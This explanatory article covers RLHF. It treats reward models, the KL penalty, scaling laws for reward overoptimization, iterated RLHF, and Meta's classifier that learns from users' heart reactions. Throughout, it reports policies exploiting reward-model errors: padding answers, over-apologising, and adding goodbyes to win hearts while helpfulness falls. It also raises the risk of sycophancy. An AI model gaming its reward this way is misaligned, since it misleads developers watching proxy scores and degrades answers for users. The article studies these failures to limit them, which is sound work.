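# How human feedback limits quality drift in language models, and what happens when feedback is scarce

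## How human ratings enter the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they would pick, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer either, so training uses the comparisons instead.

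Training raises a proxy reward, the predicted verdict of the raters, while developers want true quality, such as correct and useful answers. This mismatch can lead to quality drift, a decline in true quality over training steps or successive versions of a model, often while the measured score holds steady or rises. Human ratings can limit this drift or cause it, depending a good deal on how they are turned into a training signal.

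### From raw text to a rated model

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web and written by people. A pretrained model can continue text well but is bad at answering questions. Lambert gives the example of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an Allen Institute for AI model that has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

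OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for those later stages. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it said it had used the same method, with slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the InstructGPT method, which starts from the pretrained model GPT-3 and has three steps.

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
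2. Contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
3. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

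The third step uses no new human ratings, so human judgment enters only through the reward model. From here on, we call the language model in training the policy, which is the usual technical term. The policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the particular preferences of the first group.

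Training recipes have grown a lot since then. Tülu 3, from 2024, used around a million example answers (mostly model-written), about a million preference pairs, and then a short round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and their developers have not released full details. Many preference pairs now come from AI feedback, in which a language model judges the answers instead of a person. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models.

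### Turning comparisons into a score

Raters deliver choices ("A is better than B") and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that raters pick the higher-scoring answer more often but not always:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 in favor of A gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, so the model predicts that about 73 out of 100 raters will pick A. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

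To fit the reward model, developers minimize this loss over all the comparisons they have collected:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

Suppose the reward model scores response A 1 point higher than response B. The loss is 0.31 if a rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. When 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. The reward model therefore learns both which response most raters preferred and how large the majority was.

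Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers at a time because one ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled those from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

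Human ratings are noisy. The trained labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This figure measures agreement between two labelers, while the 73% above is the probability that a single rater picks A. Two independent raters who each pick A with probability 0.73 agree only about 61% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry assumption at least some of the pairs had gaps well above 1. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers from their own training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers from a group they had not seen with 69.6%.

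A comparison also shows only which answer the rater judged better, and Lambert points out that all the answers may be wrong. A reward model can fit every comparison in its training data and still give a decent score to a false answer, if the false answers it was compared with were worse.

### The KL penalty

If reinforcement learning simply maximized the reward, the policy would move toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy is trained to maximize the average, over answers it generates itself, of

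r(answer) − β × log( policy probability / reference probability )

If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the KL penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β, where β (beta) sets the penalty's strength. Lambert describes the KL penalty as still the most popular such restraint in 2026, and says that many alternatives appeared and then disappeared in the next generation of models.

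This objective has an exact solution. Flip its sign and divide by β, and the quantity to minimize becomes the average log of the policy's probability over [reference probability × exp(r/β)]. Rescale the bracket so that it sums to 1 over all answers, and the expression is itself a KL divergence, plus a constant that the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. So the best policy is the one that matches:

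optimal probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, 73% of raters would pick the one with the higher reward. At β = 1, the trained model also gives that answer 73% of the time when it gives one of the two. At β = 0.5, the reward gap counts double and the share rises to 88%. At β = 0.1, the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives the other answer, even though 27% of raters would pick it.

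A smaller β magnifies errors in the reward in the same way. If two answers are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 0.2, that answer gets 60% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 88% at β = 0.1, instead of half. The effect is more worrying for rare answers. Suppose the reference model produces a flawed answer once in a thousand times, and the reward model overrates it by 1 relative to everything else. At β = 0.5, the flawed answer stays under 1%. At β = 0.1, the same error gives it about 96%, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weaker.

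A high β also has a drawback, because it keeps the policy close to the reference model even where the reward model is right. The formula describes the result of perfect optimization, which a real training run with a limited number of steps may never reach, but it does show the direction in which training pushes the policy.

Ouyang and colleagues added a second restraint. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so they also kept training it on ordinary pretraining text during this stage. This greatly reduced the declines in test performance without lowering the labelers' preference for the model. Even this stage therefore used original human data (text that people wrote, rather than their ratings of a model's text) alongside ratings.

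### Who does the rating

The raters discussed so far have been annotators, people recruited to judge answers under written guidelines. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened them with a test, trained them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI instructed them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same person could judge the same answer differently under the two sets of instructions.

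Annotators mostly judge answers to other people's questions. The InstructGPT labelers had to guess what a customer meant from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

A user signal is anything a user does that developers read as a verdict on an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or a complaint in the next message. Users know what they meant by the prompt, which contractors do not, but they have no guidelines or duty to check anything, and they respond only when they feel like it. Lambert mentions a question raised by the work of OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, which is whether the person who rates an answer should also be the person who wrote the prompt. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Annotation teams can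 give the roles to different people, but a thumbs-up always comes from the user who wrote the prompt.

Annotator feedback arrives in batches under contract, while user signals arrive for as long as the product is running. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth roughly $500,000, that runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries; teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is also more awkward to train on, because the Bradley-Terry loss needs pairs of answers. Some companies train on what users click and others use it only to compare models, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which.

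### Fixed comparisons or fresh ones

Comparisons become outdated during training, whoever supplies them. Raters judge answers from the model as it is at the time, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step, and reinforcement learning then changes how the model answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model that best fits human judgment on the starting model's answers generally differs from the one that would best fit it on the current model's answers. This mismatch typically begins after the first update, and even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not remove it. They assume that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, which seems safe.

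Training on comparisons can be offline or online. In offline training, the set of comparisons is fixed before the policy starts to change. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the clearest example. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the policy's own probabilities replace the reward, then fits those probabilities directly to the stored pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. In online training, new answers are rated as the policy changes. The three-step recipe falls between the two, because the policy keeps generating new answers but a reward model trained on earlier comparisons scores them.

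Developers can move closer to the online end by collecting new ratings as the model changes. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third steps can repeat indefinitely, with new comparisons of the current best policy each time, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. Raters cannot keep pace with training because the policy changes with every update and a batch of ratings takes a week, so Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without new labels.

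The benefit of fresh data is less settled than the theory might suggest. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use it because it is much simpler. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, moved further from online training. They took preferred answers from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected answers from a tiny one, so neither came from the model being trained, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than their source. However, those pairs were synthetic and differed in quality by design. It isn't clear that the theory also holds for human judgments between two nearly equal answers, where a stale reward model has the least information for telling them apart.

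Quality drift takes two main forms. Overoptimization happens when training against a proxy reward continues past the point where true quality begins to fall. Model collapse is the loss of accuracy and diversity that can follow when developers train successive generations of models on text that earlier models wrote.

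## How quality falls while the reward score rises

During overoptimization, the proxy reward usually keeps rising while true quality falls, so the run looks fine to a developer who watches only the proxy.

The comparisons become outdated as reinforcement learning leads the policy to give answers that were rare or missing among those the raters saw. The reward model still scores these new answers, but nobody has checked those scores, and some are too high and others too low. Training makes the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones rarer, so the errors don't average out. The reward model learned from one distribution of answers and now scores another, a mismatch statisticians call distribution shift.

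Suppose the rated answers were 50 to 200 words long, and the longer ones were usually more complete. A reward model could fit those ratings well by adding a point for every 100 words. It would then score a 900-word answer 7 points above a 200-word one, although no rater saw an answer that long and most would find it tiresome. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as their example of this kind of error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Other errors are harder to foresee. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

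Random noise in the reward model doesn't by itself explain why quality falls. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves. If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than the average answer. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the answer is half a point better. Optimization partly selects for errors that raise the score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the link between score and quality weakens on unfamiliar answers.

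Ackermann and colleagues observed this in a toy task, where the answers were points on a plane and the reward model was a very small neural network. The reward model ranked points from the starting policy well but became less accurate as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

### The shape of the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimization with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human rater with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and recorded the gold score throughout. They left the KL penalty off in nearly all of the reinforcement learning runs.

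The gold score rose and then fell, and this formula fitted it well:

true gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

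With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

Quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which is 1.5 here, so d is about 4.5. The gain falls to zero where log d = α/β, which is 2.5 here, so d is about 12.2. Beyond that distance, the policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning began. The distance at which the gain reaches zero is e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

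A KL divergence of 20 can come from fairly modest changes to the probability of each token. It means that the policy's answers are typically e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as they were under the starting policy. In an answer of 100 tokens, that is an increase of about 22% per token.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α stayed nearly the same. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a d of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1, so a modestly better reward model allows much more useful training. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

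Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain followed d × (α − β × d). They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a curve to data they already had.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall in quality than for this exact formula.

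The simulated rater's labels contain no noise, and whatever it prefers counts as better by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show another source of overoptimization, the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. A policy could therefore score well with the gold model and still disappoint its users.

### Keeping the policy close

The KL penalty is the obvious restraint, but it may do no more than slow the policy down. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, as measured by KL divergence. This held with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. At a given divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy score but no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

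Stopping training early still helps considerably if the developer knows when to stop. The proxy score can't be used to decide this, because it keeps rising after quality starts to fall. The developer needs an independent check on quality, such as fresh human judgments, or a rule for how much training can safely change the policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive such a rule for an idealized case. They assume that the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain can't exceed

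σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The limit on K exists because a policy that stays close to a starting policy chosen without regard to quality can favor good answers only so much.

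Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further away can't raise this ceiling and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), which means that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by about 21%.

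They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two, but they rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

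Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward. A developer therefore can't use log(pM) as the KL limit for a real training run. The rule is more useful as a warning that a larger set of comparisons extends the safe distance only slowly.

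### Rating the new answers

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the outputs on which the reward model was accurate. Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs makes it accurate on those too. Iterated RLHF, which Meta used for Llama 2, does this in rounds.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If the total distance d is split into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

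d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

This is the same as going through the one-round curve k times. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gain of 1.8, so four rounds that each stop at their own peak would reach 7.2. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested the calculation, and they expected it to break down after some number of rounds.

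Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of chatbot requests, and the simulated rater picked the better answer in each pair. Most results come from eight runs with different random seeds.

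Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the gap between proxy and true scores narrowed. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the true scores of variants that restarted from the initial policy stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, however, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and true scores, because an average can hide large errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, these distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

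The team varied three parts of the procedure.

- **Which comparisons to use.** Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Using only the newest 1,000, or a mixed sample of constant size, did less well but still clearly beat a single round.
- **Which reward model to use.** Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores, or taking the lowest score any of them gave, came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons.
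- **Where the policy starts each round.** Going back to the original fine-tuned policy every time was the most robust choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst.

Pooling gives the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the first had 1,000, so some of the fourth model's advantage may come from quantity alone. But the variant that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first model with the same amount of data, which suggests that it matters which policy wrote the rated answers. This result is based on four seeds because the team ran out of computing time.

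Restarting the policy discards a round of optimization, but it also removes the damage from overoptimization, which is hard to repair, and keeps what earlier rounds taught in the stored comparisons. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score never got above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to long optimization narrowing the range of answers a policy gives, which leaves later training few good alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't fix the runs that had gone badly wrong.

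These results don't fully settle whether Gao and colleagues' formula is right. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, which was the worst option in practice, but it also works best when each round stops near its peak. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 training steps with a very weak KL penalty, well past the point where quality began to fall. Continuing from the last policy might do better if each round stopped near its peak. But gains leveled off after three rounds, which is evidence against expecting each new round to help as much as the one before.

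Three rounds shouldn't be treated as a rule for deployed models. The models in the study were tiny, and the simulated rater, unlike a team of people, applied exactly the same standard in every round, at no cost and without delay. Fluent answers also can't mislead a simulated rater the way they can mislead a person, unless the gold model has the same weakness. The study is still good evidence that fresh comparisons can correct a reward model's errors when the rater is reliable.

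### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to get the benefit of fresh ratings without collecting any. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, retrains the reward model on the original comparisons but counts some of them more heavily than others. Each comparison gets an importance weight:

weight = (current probability of chosen × current probability of rejected) / (starting probability of chosen × starting probability of rejected)

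If the chosen answer has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the pair's weight in the reward model's loss is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The rater's verdict on a pair doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers, so the old label is still valid. With unlimited comparisons, this weighting produces the reward model that best fits human judgment on the current policy's answers. In the toy task, retraining this way brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

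For language models, Ackermann and colleagues paused policy training to retrain the reward model with the weights, then continued. They also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, reasoning that the new reward model should be accurate there. In summarizing Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% with two retrainings, averaged over three seeds and judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With GPT-4.1 nano supplying both the training labels and the final judgments, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% in a single run. Training took about 19% longer.

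So the method does improve the policy without new labels. Whether the importance weights are responsible is another matter. Ackermann and colleagues took the method apart in a set of single-seed runs on the summarization task:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With a reset of the optimizer and value estimates | 60.0% |
| With a moved KL reference, but the original reward model | 67.5% |
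| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

The full method gained 12.1 points over ordinary training, and moving the KL reference alone gained 7.9. That leaves 1.1 to 4.2 points for the reweighted reward model, depending on which version of the full method is the fairer comparison. In the three-seed experiments on the same task, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 to 2.9 points for these methods, so a single run of each is weak evidence for a difference of that size.

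The weights were also extremely mild. Exact weights are hard to use with language models because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token in two 50-token answers becomes 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few pairs with weights like that can outweigh all the others. Ackermann and colleagues therefore capped the weights at 10 and raised them to the power 0.001. As a result, no pair could count more than about 0.2% above its unweighted value, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would still count about 90% as much as before.

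They also tried weaker flattening, without the cap. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. All four beat ordinary training, which gave 64.4% in the same set of runs, but stronger weighting didn't produce better results. The reported comparisons don't include the natural control, a reward model retrained with all weights equal. The improvement could therefore come partly from using a newly trained reward model with different accidental errors, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

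Moving the KL reference helped a lot even though the reward model stayed the same. This is odd, because it lets the policy drift further from the answers the reward model can score reliably. One explanation is that the original penalty was too strong. When Ackermann and colleagues weakened it in ordinary training, the score improved but did not reach that of the full method. Moving the reference in stages may allow more progress than a single loose penalty, at least until the reward model's errors outweigh the gains.

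Even exact weights could not make up for answers missing from the old comparisons. A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so each would eventually appear in unlimited data, but real datasets are finite. The dataset in these experiments had 278,496 pairs, or about 557,000 answers. A kind of answer that the starting policy gives once in a million times would more likely than not be missing. If it did appear once and the new policy now gave it half the time, that answer alone would contribute a factor of 500,000 to the weight, and the reward model would depend almost entirely on one rater's choice. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight doubles, it takes about four times as many comparisons to keep the bound the same.

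Suppose reinforcement learning has led the policy to apologize in every answer, and no rater has rejected an answer for apologizing too much. Reweighting the existing ratings can't teach the reward model that people dislike this, but a few dozen ratings of the new answers might.

Some newer methods continually update the reward model as the policy changes, also without asking people again. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, after finding that they differ when the policy is exploiting the reward. This could help detect the exploitation. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has the reward model sort the policy's new answers into good and bad, drop the ambiguous ones, and train on the rest. The reward model then trains on current answers, but it uses its own labels. If it already overrates apologies, it will probably label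 apologetic answers as good.

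## Turning thumbs and reactions from users into a reward

Users of a deployed chatbot react to its current answers, so they can supply the fresh ratings a reward model needs as the policy changes. But users give a thumbs-up or a heart to a single answer rather than comparing two, and they don't react to most answers. Developers therefore need a way to turn these sparse reactions into a reward.

### Predicting a reaction

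The usual way is to train a classifier that reads the conversation and the answer and estimates p, the probability that the user will react. For each answer in the training data,

loss = −log p if the user reacted, or −log(1 − p) if the user did not

At p = 0.1, the loss is 2.30 if the user reacted and 0.11 if not. Once the classifier is trained, p can serve as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes answers with a high p more common.

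Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss doesn't compare two answers to the same prompt. To measure how much that matters, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a public set of paired comparisons from the AI company Anthropic and deleted one answer from each pair at random. They labeled the other 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew and was marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

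Missing pairs are therefore a modest handicap. But a rater had judged every answer in that dataset, and most users of a live product never judge anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) sorts answers by whether the user liked them and whether the user tends to give feedback. Only answers that meet both conditions get a positive label. The rest get a zero, so a satisfied user who does nothing looks the same as an annoyed one. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which describes a model that learns from users' replies, is more cautious and counts silence as no clear verdict.

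If only people who like an answer give it a heart, then

P(heart) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user taps the heart, given that they like it)

Suppose answer A pleases 90% of users and one in 2,000 of those taps the heart, while answer B pleases 50% and one in 500 of those taps it. A gets a heart 0.045% of the time and B 0.1%, so a classifier that accurately predicts hearts scores B more than twice as high. Training against the classifier can raise either the share of users who are pleased or the share of pleased users who tap the heart, but only the share who are pleased reflects the answer's quality.

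The second factor also depends on the user and on the product's design. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that hard-to-find controls and unclear wording were common. They also point out that developers can only guess from a yes-or-no vote which part of the answer the user was voting on.

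### Training directly on good and bad labels

A developer who has thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up doesn't need a classifier. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains the policy directly on answers labeled good or bad, and the two kinds don't have to come from the same prompts. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

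For each labeled answer, KTO starts from

r = log( policy probability / reference probability )

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own answers to the prompt, in other words the KL divergence from the reference model. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is

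good answer: λ_good × (1 − σ(β × (r − z)))

bad answer: λ_bad × (1 − σ(β × (z − r)))

The loss on a good answer falls as the policy makes that answer more likely relative to the reference point, and the loss on a bad answer falls as the policy makes it less likely. The two λs weight the good and bad labels, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the reference point, z, discourages crude changes to the policy. If a crude change makes a good answer more likely but also moves the policy far from the reference model, z rises along with r and the loss barely changes. To reduce the loss, the policy has to learn what is specific to the good answers. Computing z exactly would be slow, so they estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt. Removing z lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 4 points.

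The loss is steepest where r equals z and flattens in both directions. In a 100-token answer, a gap of 30 between r and z means a change of about 35% per token. With β = 0.1, the slope at that gap is only 18% of its maximum. So a user's "good" label has little effect if the policy has become very unlikely to give that answer. This helps when the user tapped the wrong button, but, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, KTO can also give little weight to correct labels that are hard to learn from.

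In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO on the same data. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

KTO also worked with lopsided data. In one test, the team threw away 90% of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and set λ_good to 13.33 and λ_bad to 1 to compensate. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. As a rule of thumb, they suggest making the total weight of the good answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones.

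The labels in these experiments came from splitting up existing preference data rather than from users' thumbs, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests with deployed models. KTO also needs examples labeled bad, and hearts only mark good ones. If a developer counted silence as bad and one message in a thousand got a heart, the rule of thumb would make each heart count as much as 1,000 to 1,500 silent answers, even though users liked many of those answers. The flat part of the loss also doesn't protect against habits that users share. If people tend to give hearts to goodbyes, KTO would learn that pattern because it is easy to learn.

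A classifier has one practical advantage over KTO, which is that it can score the new answers that a policy produces during reinforcement learning.

### Meta's love classifier

Meta built such a classifier for Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. Users can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. They do so for about 0.1% of messages.

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to retention, which they defined as still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after the first day. With other first-day activity held constant, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a user's first-day messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may arise because people who already like the product are more likely both to give hearts and to keep using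 it. The largest gain Meta achieved in the rate of hearts was also far smaller than 10 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused retention, that gain would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

The training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and a label for whether it got a heart. Han and colleagues oversampled the hearts so that they made up 10% of the data. The oversampling multiplies the classifier's predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so its output is useful for comparing answers but far too high as a probability.

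In the first of two checks, the classifier was given one message with a heart and one without, and it scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. But the messages came from different kinds of conversations, so a classifier could do fairly well just by recognizing the kinds in which people give hearts. The second check is more convincing. The team had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, so differences in the classifier's average scores had to come from the answers. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried each version, though with only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

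On this basis, Han and colleagues suggest that Meta could block any release that the classifier predicts will lower the rate of heart reactions. But none of the ten versions had been optimized for hearts, so the correlation can't show that the score stays reliable once a policy is trained against it.

The team then trained three variants of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators' comparisons. They differed only in the weight on the love score. Meta tested each variant on about a million prompts from real users.

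| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, the moderate variant adds roughly 97 hearts to a baseline of 1,000, and the aggressive variant adds roughly 280. The 95% interval for the increase is about 1% to 19% for the moderate variant and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, which is doubtful because some users send many of them. The true uncertainty is probably larger, and the moderate variant's gain could be close to zero, though the evidence for the aggressive variant's gain is much stronger.

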